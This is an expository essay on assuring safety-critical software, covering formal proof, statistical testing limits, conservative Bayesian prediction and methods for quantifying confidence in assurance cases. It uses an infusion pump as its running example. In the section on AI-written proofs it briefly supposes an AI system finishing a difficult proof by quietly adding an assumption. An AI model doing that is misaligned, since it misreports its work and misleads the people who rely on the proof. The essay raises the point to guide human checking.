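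Fetzer seems right that no proof unconditionally covers a physical machine, but that doesn't make conditional proofs useless. Lawrence Paulson, who works on computer-checked proof, gives roughly this reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He compares verification to physics, where people prove theorems about models of planets and then make good predictions with them. He accepts that such models rest on induction and that things could go differently tomorrow. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He has more respect for Avra Cohn, who in 1989 criticised particular exaggerated claims about what verifiers had proved.

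Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what his team still tests. The list includes code assumed correct in the proof, configurations outside the proof, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. That last test would be pointless if a proof settled whether the specification was right. Verification has changed what these engineers test for, but they do not seem to disagree with De Millo and colleagues about the informal step.

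### Proof among other kinds of argument

Proof covers only part of what a safety case has to show, so engineers need to combine it with other reasoning. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, classify arguments by the rules that lead from evidence to claim. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to show that a claim is true or false. Their example is the claim that a chemical plant does not hold enough of two chemicals to form a critical explosive mass. A probabilistic argument uses statistics, for instance to combine the failure rates of several components. A qualitative argument relies on compliance with standards or design rules that are indirectly linked to safety, such as a requirement that a pump's factory follow a quality system.

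Deterministic arguments vary in rigour. Bishop and Bloomfield include among them careful reasoning that no machine has checked and tests that cover every required behaviour. A machine-checked proof is the most rigorous kind. If the checker is sound, the proof's steps are valid, and any remaining doubt is about the premises or what the conclusion means.

In a later paper with Sofia Guerra, *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop and Bloomfield prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic to qualitative, all else being equal. Often it is not equal. A proof of the wrong specification is less useful to a hospital than a nurse's remark that the old pumps used to restart by themselves, even though the remark is the weakest kind of evidence.

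The 1995 paper also explains how to combine different types of argument. Suppose engineers prove that a plant is safe if at least two feed pumps are always available. A separate calculation gives the chance that this assumption fails, and the claim becomes, say, a 0.999 chance of safe operation per year. The infusion pump's maker could do the same with the assumption that the processor runs at full speed. If that holds in 999 uses out of 1,000, the proof supports a timely stop command in at least 999 of them, if the model is accurate.

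Converting a proof into a failure rate needs more care. Bishop and Bloomfield allow a probabilistic argument to use a failure rate of zero for a subsystem that has been proved free of design faults. For the controller, a zero would be justified only if all four further claims in the table were certain. Someone reading the final calculation would see the zero but probably not these conditions.

They suggest protecting a case against such errors with two separate chains of argument, each sufficient on its own. The maker might combine the proof with a thousand timed stops. The chains must not share assumptions, though, and here they easily could. If the engineers ran all thousand tests on mains power, both chains would depend on the processor running at full speed, and both would fail when the battery ran low.

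### Whether the inside of a case should be deductive

Bloomfield and Rushby keep mathematical proofs outside the assurance case and use their results as evidence in it. The case contains a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y", with supporting claims about why people can trust the tools. Rushby and safety engineers at York, including Hawkins and Kelly, disagree about the reasoning that connects such claims to the claim that the system is safe. Rushby wants every step to be deductive, while the York engineers accept steps that only make a conclusion more likely.

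Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, argues that engineers should not be content with an inductive step, in which the subclaims suggest a claim without guaranteeing it. There must be a missing premise that would complete the step, since otherwise the step is a fallacy. If the engineers know anything about this premise, it is irresponsible to leave it out, and if they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt it creates.

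This reasoning is hasty, because people can know the size of a gap in their knowledge without knowing what is in it. Suppose that one in twenty past hazard analyses of a certain type missed a serious hazard. Engineers would then have a rough idea of how far to trust the next one, even though they couldn't name what it might miss. Rushby would count that record as evidence about whether their list of hazards is complete, but classifying it that way doesn't reduce the doubt.

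The York engineers put such doubts in separate confidence arguments, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. Rushby objects that nobody has a method for deciding how much a confidence claim adds to an inductive step, or how many such claims are enough, so nervous writers will keep adding more.

Rushby thinks deductive steps are easier to review, because a reviewer can take each step separately and check only whether the claim must be true if the subclaims are. An inductive step leaves a gap between the subclaims and the claim, and the reviewer may have to search the rest of the case for something that fills it. One objection is that deduction needs stronger subclaims, which may have weaker evidence behind them. Rushby replies that if neither the deductive nor the inductive version of the argument is satisfactory, the engineers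 should change the system's design.

Patrick Graydon, who worked on the York proposal, is unconvinced. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he considers the argument from a list of hazards, which becomes deductive once someone adds the premise that the list is complete. He says this change "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

Rushby concedes most of this. He accepts that an assurance case is inductive and says that, philosophically, it is "hubris" to claim to have listed every condition that matters. In 2015 he called his proposal radical and did not know whether it would be feasible in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat the premises, and therefore the conclusion, as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, though they set a high bar by requiring the whole argument to be indefeasible. Graydon does not deny that the hazard argument can take a deductive form, or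 that engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification.

"We have found all the hazards" is a bolder claim than "we looked for hazards properly", so it may provoke reviewers to attack it. They may instead accept it without scrutiny because it is part of a neat logical argument. Philosophy can't settle which happens more often, because the remaining question is largely about how people react.

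Graydon looked for evidence on a related proposal, to write assurance arguments in formal languages so that software could check them. He found twenty papers that suggested some version of this, and none had substantial evidence of a benefit. His search was limited because he selected the papers by himself and read only the first sixty results when a search returned many. However, his aim was to find the range of proposals, not to count them. According to Graydon, only Rushby candidly acknowledges that the benefit is still a hypothesis.

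Graydon also doubts that software would catch the mistakes people actually make. A program can "prove" that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. An earlier review by William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons and 10 of ambiguous language. Graydon says none was strictly an error of logical form.

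Rushby cites the same review in favour of deduction. He grants that the fallacies were not exactly logical errors, but says the discipline of writing deductive arguments would make such fallacies rarer and easier to detect. The review isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because none of the three cases was deductive. Graydon proposes experiments that would help, such as giving volunteers formal and informal versions of an argument and measuring how well they understand each. He worries that managers and mechanical engineers, who have to use a safety case for years, may be unable to read a formal one. Hawkins now expects more from improving how people develop safety cases than from any new notation.

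### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) describes how Igor Konnov used AI assistance to prove the safety of the Ben-Or protocol, a procedure by which computers reach agreement even if some of them fail. He did this in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verification was "out of the question". Aktagon considers that plausible for the time but says that AI tools are rapidly closing the gap.

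This weakens their argument about unread proofs. If a small, well-tested checker has accepted all 20,000 lines, it matters much less that no person will read them. It also matters little whether the AI system that wrote them is trustworthy, because the checker should reject a faulty step whoever wrote it. People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. They also have to read its assumptions, since an AI system could finish a difficult proof by quietly adding an assumption.

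De Millo and colleagues objected that programmers change real software constantly, and that verifying a modified program might be as hard as verifying the original. That objection is weaker when producing a new proof takes little effort. The pump's maker could request a new proof after every change, using a more detailed model that includes how long the sensor's signal lasts. The maker could also remove each assumption in turn and check whether the proof still succeeds. It would fail without the assumption about processor speed, which might lead someone to think of the battery.

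AI also makes specifications easier to write, but the hard part is deciding whether a specification is the right one. Aktagon points to languages such as Quint, which let people explore edge cases interactively and bring a specification closer to what they intended. For the pump, an engineer could check whether the specification rules out the run in which the motor restarts after two seconds. It does not, so the specification needs another line. This is a good check, but it depends on somebody imagining the bad run, or on a tool producing it and somebody recognising it as bad.

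The danger is greatest when one AI system writes both the program and the specification. De Millo and colleagues held that a proof of agreement between the two has value only if people derived them independently. Aktagon calls this argument weak, since humans decide which to change when the two conflict. But they can do this only if a conflict appears. If an AI system reads "stop for air" as "send a stop command", it may make the same mistake in the code and in the specification. The two will then agree, and the checker will accept the proof. Having someone else write the specification, from the nurses' description and without looking at the code, would restore some independence.

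Aktagon also maintains that "only humans define what 'correct' means". People do have that authority, but they can exercise it only over specifications they understand. The pump's property fits on one line, and a nurse could follow an explanation of it. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and observe that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves. If an AI system drafts a specification of that length and an official approves it unread, their complaint about verifications applies to the specification instead, and a proof checker can't help with that.

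## What testing and past operation can support: the mathematical results

A test runs the actual pump, including its battery, so it can expose mistakes that a proof doesn't rule out. But engineers can't test every situation in which a pump could encounter a bubble, so they have to infer its future behaviour from a limited number of past successes. Mathematics helps determine how strongly those successes support a safety claim, and for the most demanding claims they provide very little support.

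### The failure-free test rule

Call every occasion on which the pump has to stop for air a demand. Suppose that demands are independent of one another and that the pump fails on each with the same probability, *p*. It then gets through *n* demands without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is below some limit, testers make *n* large enough that a pump exactly at the limit would pass the whole test only once in a hundred attempts:

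> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives *n* ≈ 4.6/*p*

The second step is to take logarithms of both sides. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 95% confidence, the 4.6 becomes 3.0.

If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the pump has to stop correctly about 46,000 times in a row. At one test a minute, that takes 32 days. The thousand timed stops in the previous section would support a limit of only about 1 in 217. For systems that run continuously, the rule applies to hours of operation instead of demands. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a system has to run for 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) without failing.

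Nuclear regulators use the rule. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives 1 in 10,000 per demand as the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system. When EDF and AREVA sought approval for a reactor design, they proposed 5,000 tests of its shutdown system and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator. The regulator replied, in ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, that it still expected 50,000 tests. By the rule, 5,000 successes support a limit of about 1 in 1,100, and 50,000 support about 1 in 11,000, just enough to claim 1 in 10,000. EDF's 2017 plan for Hinkley Point C, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, was to run 50,000 tests on the final software.

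"99% confidence" means that a system at the limit would probably have failed by now, not that there is a 99% chance that the system is good enough. Suppose that one pump design in a hundred never fails, and that the other 99 fail once in 10,000 demands on average. After 46,000 tests of each, the good design has passed, and so has about one of the 99 bad ones. A design that has passed is therefore about as likely to be bad as good. To calculate the chance that a system is good enough from a test result, someone has to supply a prior, which gives the probability of each failure rate before the test.

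The rule also holds only under conditions that are easy to violate. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that the inputs in the tests or records must have exactly the same distribution as those in future use. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that never appeared in years of records. In another of his examples, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

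Testers must also notice every failure, and earlier runs must not affect later ones. A reactor protection system can meet this last condition if it returns to the same starting state after each demand. An operating system usually can't, because it runs for months and keeps past inputs in memory. Ladkin considers the method nearly infeasible for operating systems, although IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety electronics, recommends it for them.

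### Why the highest claims are out of reach

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen only about once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) think this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the requirement.

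Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict. Assuming that the chance of failure per input stays constant, they calculate how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

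Testing faster than real time can help only with systems that spend most of their time waiting for input. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the average testing time at 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has no idle time for testers to skip. The infusion pump may go for days without encountering a bubble, so a month of tests can stand in for many years of use.

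Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as developers fix it also suggests that very high reliability would take impractically long to reach. Butler and Finelli fitted a simple curve to the failure rates of six experimental programs and extended it to the level that aircraft need. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.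 Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out seems to require another long period without failures.

The most quoted result in Littlewood and Strigini's paper comes from Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior and updates it as evidence arrives. They assume that the failure rate is constant and that the tests represent real use. They first imagine an observer who knows nothing about the system and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t₀* hours without a failure, this observer should think that the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

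> *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours without failure would require observing a billion such hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already gives it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only about four percentage points.

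Past operation has the same limitation as testing. Rushby's *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* gives a figure of 62 million flight hours for the Airbus A320 family. If the aircraft's software had never changed and never caused a catastrophe in that time, the test rule would support an upper limit of one failure in about 13 million hours, which is more than 70 times the rate the requirement allows. Good records can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

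Safety standards do not resolve this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, yet states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For continuous operation, that level requires less than one failure in 100 million hours, which would take over 50,000 years of testing to demonstrate. Aviation's software guidance set no numerical reliability target because its writers trusted none of the available estimation methods. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this amounted to demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying software by "some other, insufficient method".

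### Confidence that there are no faults

Twenty years later, Strigini helped work out how those other methods might be sufficient after all. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) start from the possibility that a program has no faults. Software does not wear out, so a program without faults never fails. Bishop and Bloomfield's rule allowed engineers to enter a failure rate of zero for software proved free of design faults. Strigini and Povyakalo instead ask how probable it is that the failure rate is zero.

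Rushby uses their model to explain how aircraft certification works. He writes the probability of surviving *n* independent demands as

> pnf + (1 − pnf)(1 − pF|f)ⁿ

Here pnf is the assessor's confidence that the software has no faults, and pF|f is the chance that it fails on a demand if it does have faults. The first term covers software that cannot fail. The second covers software that could fail but happens not to. If pnf is 0.9 and faulty software fails once in 10,000 demands, the results are:

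| Demands | Chance that faulty software survives | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905 = 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 0.000045 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000045 = 0.900005 |

By 100,000 demands, the second term is almost zero, but the total will never fall below 0.9. No feasible test can establish a lower limit like this. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it never fails, engineers would need to know that its failure rate is no more than about 1 in 100,000, which by the test rule takes 460,000 successful tests. Being 90% confident that the system has no faults also makes the probability that it never fails at least 90%.

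The official wording for aircraft is that catastrophic failures are "not anticipated to occur" in the life of all aeroplanes of one type. A pnf of 0.9 appears to satisfy this if 90% confidence counts as not anticipating a failure, but Rushby points out that authorities who approve ten types on this basis should expect one to have faulty software. If that software failed once in 10,000 flights, a crash would be almost certain. The authorities therefore also need evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had faults. A moderate amount of experience helps here. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so test flights can support a prediction for the first six months. Those months then support a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger, and the authorities can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Rushby knows of no other credible scientific account of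 how certification works.

This account depends on the 0.9, and testing can do little to justify that figure. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the pump's software has no faults, and the only alternative is that it fails once in a million demands. Software with that failure rate has a 95.5% chance of passing 46,000 tests, so a pass raises the assessor's confidence only to 90.4%. The rest of that confidence has to come from how people built and checked the software, and from a judgement about how much that is worth.

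A developer's record could in principle justify the number. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who starts with no opinion about a method, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Eight fault-free products in a row would therefore justify a probability of 0.9 that the ninth is fault-free, provided that it resembled the others. But nobody can know that the first eight were fault-free, because they may have faults that nobody has found. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate so close to zero that it would not matter over the period in question. They also admit that good evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available.

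Checking the theory directly is difficult for the same reason. Nobody expects to see faults or failures in the best software, so researchers cannot judge a standard by counting how many it prevents. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to validate the step from confidence in fault-freeness to predictions of failure-free operation.

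What counts as a fault also matters. For Strigini and Povyakalo, a fault is anything in the software that would violate a safety requirement in use. Rushby counts departures from the software's written requirements and leaves the quality of those requirements to a separate assurance task. On Rushby's definition, the pump that restarts with a bubble still in the line could have fault-free software, so a pnf of 0.9 would give no assurance that the patient is protected from that hazard.

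### Looking for the worst prior

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly provide one. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise starts from "the inevitability of uncertainty".

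In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they are willing to, and the prediction comes from whichever prior consistent with their statement gives the worst result. Suppose an assessor will say only that she is 99% confident that the pump's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. Her statement doesn't rule out a pump that always fails, so the worst prior puts 99% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 1% on certain failure. The chance that the pump fails on its next demand could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 99. Her 1% doubt contributes about a hundred times as much to this figure as the 1 in 10,000 failure rate does. To guarantee that the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000, she would have to be 99.91% confident in the same bound on the failure rate.

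Test results change which prior is worst. A single successful test rules out a pump that always fails. A pump that fails once in a trillion demands would almost certainly pass every test, but it would also do little harm. The worst case is somewhere in between, at a failure rate low enough for the pump to pass the tests but high enough to cause failures later.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, when an assessor states only a value for pnf, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. Suppose that pnf is 0.9, the pump has passed 46,000 tests, and the maker wants to know the chance that it will survive the next 46,000 demands. The worst rate is then about 1 failure in 64,000 demands, so the chance of survival is at least 97.4%, given the assumptions. For a future period nine times as long as the testing, the minimum drops to 93%, and it approaches 90% as the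 period grows. Rushby says that survival is "well above the floor" when past experience covers at least a tenth of the total period. That seems generous, because at a tenth the minimum is only three percentage points above the 90% floor.

Assuming that a faulty pump is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1 gives a far more optimistic prediction than the worst prior does. The assessor might make this assumption because it seems harmless and even cautious, since a faulty pump would then fail half the time on average. After 46,000 successes, nearly all of those rates are very unlikely, and the predicted chance of a failure in the next 46,000 demands drops to about 1 in 830,000, compared with 1 in 38 under the worst prior. Her pnf and the test results are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from what she assumes about a faulty pump's failure rate.

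The method still depends on the same conditions as the test rule, including independent demands and realistic tests. A prior that is worst for one question may be optimistic for another, so engineers cannot assume that other figures from the same calculation, such as the updated confidence in fault-freeness, are conservative. The assessor must also supply pnf. Strigini and Povyakalo's doubts about experts are a good reason to ask for one number instead of a whole distribution, but they apply to that number too. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the method to turn confidence in a safety case into a worst-case prediction of reliability, and explicitly treats that confidence as a subjective judgement. Calculating the confidence through a whole argument is a separate problem.

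A single failure also ends the argument, because it proves the software has a fault and so reduces pnf to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength. When a product with a reputation for being practically fault-free fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the cause. They might show that the design was not to blame, or fix the fault and start again with a new product and a new prior.

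### Two lines of evidence

All these calculations depend on assumptions that assessors may doubt. Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple, conservative approach, which is to treat the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. The assessors' doubt then limits how confident they can be in the claim. If there is a 1% chance that the pump's tests do not represent hospital use, this approach cannot support more than 99% confidence, even after a million successful stops.

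Engineers often respond by adding a second line of evidence, as Bishop and Bloomfield suggest. Bloomfield and Littlewood have studied these "multi-legged" arguments mathematically. British nuclear regulation requires a similar argument with two legs. One leg has to show that the developers did excellent work, and the other consists of checks, which can include statistical testing, by people independent of the suppliers.

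Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assumptions behind the pump's proof are false and a 5% chance that those behind its tests are. If these doubts are independent, the chance that both lines of evidence fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose 4 of the 5 percentage points come from an assumption both lines share, about the processor's speed. The chance that both fail is then slightly over 4%. The second line has reduced the doubt only from 5% to about 4%, and multiplying the two figures would understate the remaining doubt by a factor of sixteen.

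Two lines of argument can fail together even if they share no assumption. Researchers discovered this with programs before they applied it to arguments. Some developers of critical systems have several teams write the same program separately and choose the output by vote, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the programs had failed independently.

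One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. The real figure is 1 in 10,000, because both programs fail only on the hard inputs. The same can happen with evidence. A subtle timing fault that reviewers find hard to see may also be hard to trigger in a test, so if the reviewers missed it, the testers probably did too.

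It is also hard to find out how independent two lines are. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, the system would fail a thousand times as often as independence would predict, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Any estimate of independence at this level therefore rests on judgement, as pnf does.

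Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining a successful development method with a long failure-free test. The method justifies a moderately strong prior and the test improves it somewhat, but they did not expect the result to come close to the levels aviation requires. ONR's inspectors should be similarly wary when operators claim a large reduction in risk from combining several low-integrity computer systems, because their software may fail for a common reason. Together, such systems should normally get credit for preventing no more than about nine failures in ten.

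## Calculating confidence through an argument, and the counterexamples

Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case predictions start from an assessor's numerical confidence that a system has no faults. The assessor could state this number directly for the whole system, but since the 1990s researchers have proposed ways to calculate such numbers. In most of these methods, assessors rate each piece of evidence in an assurance case, and formulas combine the ratings claim by claim up to the top-level claim.

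### What a confidence number means

A confidence number is usually a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that the pump's software contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines that a fault might switch on. The program either contains such code or it doesn't, and the 95% represents her degree of belief given what she knows, not the share of similar programs she has examined and found clean. A colleague who reads the same test reports could arrive at 80% without making a calculation error.

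Probabilities can also appear inside a claim. For example, "the pump fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000" is a claim about the pump, which engineers can test by counting failures. Someone who says they are 90% confident in that claim is using a second probability to describe how strongly they believe it.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such numbers can be worth having because words can mislead too. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on calculated risks despite their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, point out that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. A 0.9 based on a thousand timed stops looks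 the same as a 0.9 based on a hunch, and still does after a formula has propagated both through the argument.

### Weighing one piece of evidence

Before combining anything, an assessor needs to know whether a piece of evidence is any use. Good's measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if *C* were false:

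> log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

Suppose a motor that stops within 0.4 seconds passes the maker's timed test 98% of the time, and a slower motor passes 2% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 49, and its logarithm to base 10 is about 1.7. If the timer is jammed at 0.38 seconds, as in the earlier example, every motor passes, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

An assessor who was 90% confident in the motor beforehand should be 99.8% confident after a pass with a working timer. After a pass with the jammed timer, she should still be 90% confident. None of that 90% came from the test, though it might look respectable in a report. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby first use measures like Good's to decide whether evidence discriminates well enough, and only then carry the updated confidence, P(*C* | *E*), up the argument. The 2% is difficult to estimate from data because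 the maker would have to test motors known to be slow, and it may not have any.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If she doesn't assume independence, she can add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% make 50%, so the probability that all ten are true is at least 0.50.

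Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer recommend either for general use. In both, confidence can only fall as it passes up the argument, so a large case ends with a low number unless the assessor is nearly certain of every subclaim. With a hundred subclaims at 0.95, multiplying the confidences gives 0.006, and adding the doubts leaves a confidence of zero. To finish at 0.95 by multiplication, the assessor would need a confidence of about 0.9995 in each subclaim. The results also take almost no account of the argument itself, since regrouping the hundred subclaims under different headings would give the same answer. A second independent check of the same property would even lower the result, because it is one more number to multiply.

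Multiplication is still right when each subclaim builds on the one before it. Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. Its developer would have to detect the attack (48%), then revise the safety case in time (81%), then take the system offline in time (56%). The product is about 22%. The steps need not be independent, because each later percentage is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

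### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. The user supplies a probability for each quantity that has no arrow pointing to it and a table of conditional probabilities for each of the others. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example about software testing, the specification is 99% likely to be correct. If it is correct, the software is 99% likely to be correct and the test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test has passed) is 95% likely to be correct. If the specification is wrong, those figures drop to 50% and 2%. Incorrect software passes its tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one.

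How likely is incorrect software to pass? Learning that the software is incorrect raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 1% to 34%, which in turn raises the chance of a bad oracle from 6% to 36%. The answer is therefore

> 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14

Someone who treated the software and the oracle as unrelated would get about 0.06, less than half as much. The networks are attractive mainly because they can represent this kind of dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which cannot follow from their printed table, because a weighted average of 5% and 30% cannot exceed 30%. They say that they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", so the figure itself matters little, but such an error is easy to miss in the output of a software tool.

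Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. In a version by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, she divides a total of 1 between "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain" for each piece of evidence. Suppose she gives a fault tree analysis 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and a set of test results 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine them, she multiplies each part of one rating by each part of the other. The products that pair "sufficient" with "sufficient" or "uncertain" add up to 0.66. Those that pair "sufficient" with "insufficient" are contradictory and add up to 0.19. She discards the contradictory products and rescales the rest, which gives 0.66/0.81, or 0.815, for "sufficient". Researchers have proposed many alternative rules for combining ratings, partly because they disagree about how to treat contradictions.

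Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also divides opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It adds a fourth input, the base rate, which is the probability that the claim would have without any evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain how to derive an opinion from counts. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, and the usual setting for a true-or-false claim, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is the remainder. Ten timed stops without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With a base rate of one half, this opinion becomes a probability of 11/12, or 0.92. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the same probability for ten successes in a row.

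Suppose a second report reanalyses the same ten stops and somebody combines the two reports as if they were independent. Belief rises to 0.91 and uncertainty falls to 0.09, although nobody has timed another pump. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that assurance cases often violate the independence assumption, for example when several measurements of an AI model use the same dataset.

Their method makes people put a number on each warrant as well as on the evidence. In their worked example, they give every warrant a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even when they set belief in all the evidence to 1, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds its own uncertainty.

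### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Most of these methods were published with a worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve of them by trying to reproduce each example and then varying it. They kept the example's weights and rules where possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Varying the examples produced implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the last had one that was unsuitable for variation.

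One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns Ayoub and colleagues' method. The counterexample extends the original argument from two hazards to twenty-one. For each of the first twenty, a formal proof is meant to show that the hazard cannot occur, and the assessor rates the proof 0.8 for sufficiency. The last hazard has the 0.815 from the fault tree and the tests. The method averages the twenty-one values with equal weights, which gives 0.801 for the claim that all the hazards are under control.

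Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for the twentieth hazard, so its proof does not show what it was meant to. The assessor lowers its rating to 0.05, but the average falls only to 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues come closest to a test for accepting an argument when they say that uncertainty should not be high relative to sufficiency, and here uncertainty is 0.096. The case passes, although nobody has real evidence that the twentieth hazard is under control.

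Graydon and Holloway then redefine the first nineteen hazards as a single broad one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency falls to 0.079 and that the case now fails. But they seem to have divided by twenty-one when only three hazards remained. The correct average is 0.555, and with uncertainty at about 0.07 the case would still pass. The effect is smaller than they reported, but it is still odd that confidence should drop from 0.765 to 0.555 because someone grouped the hazards differently.

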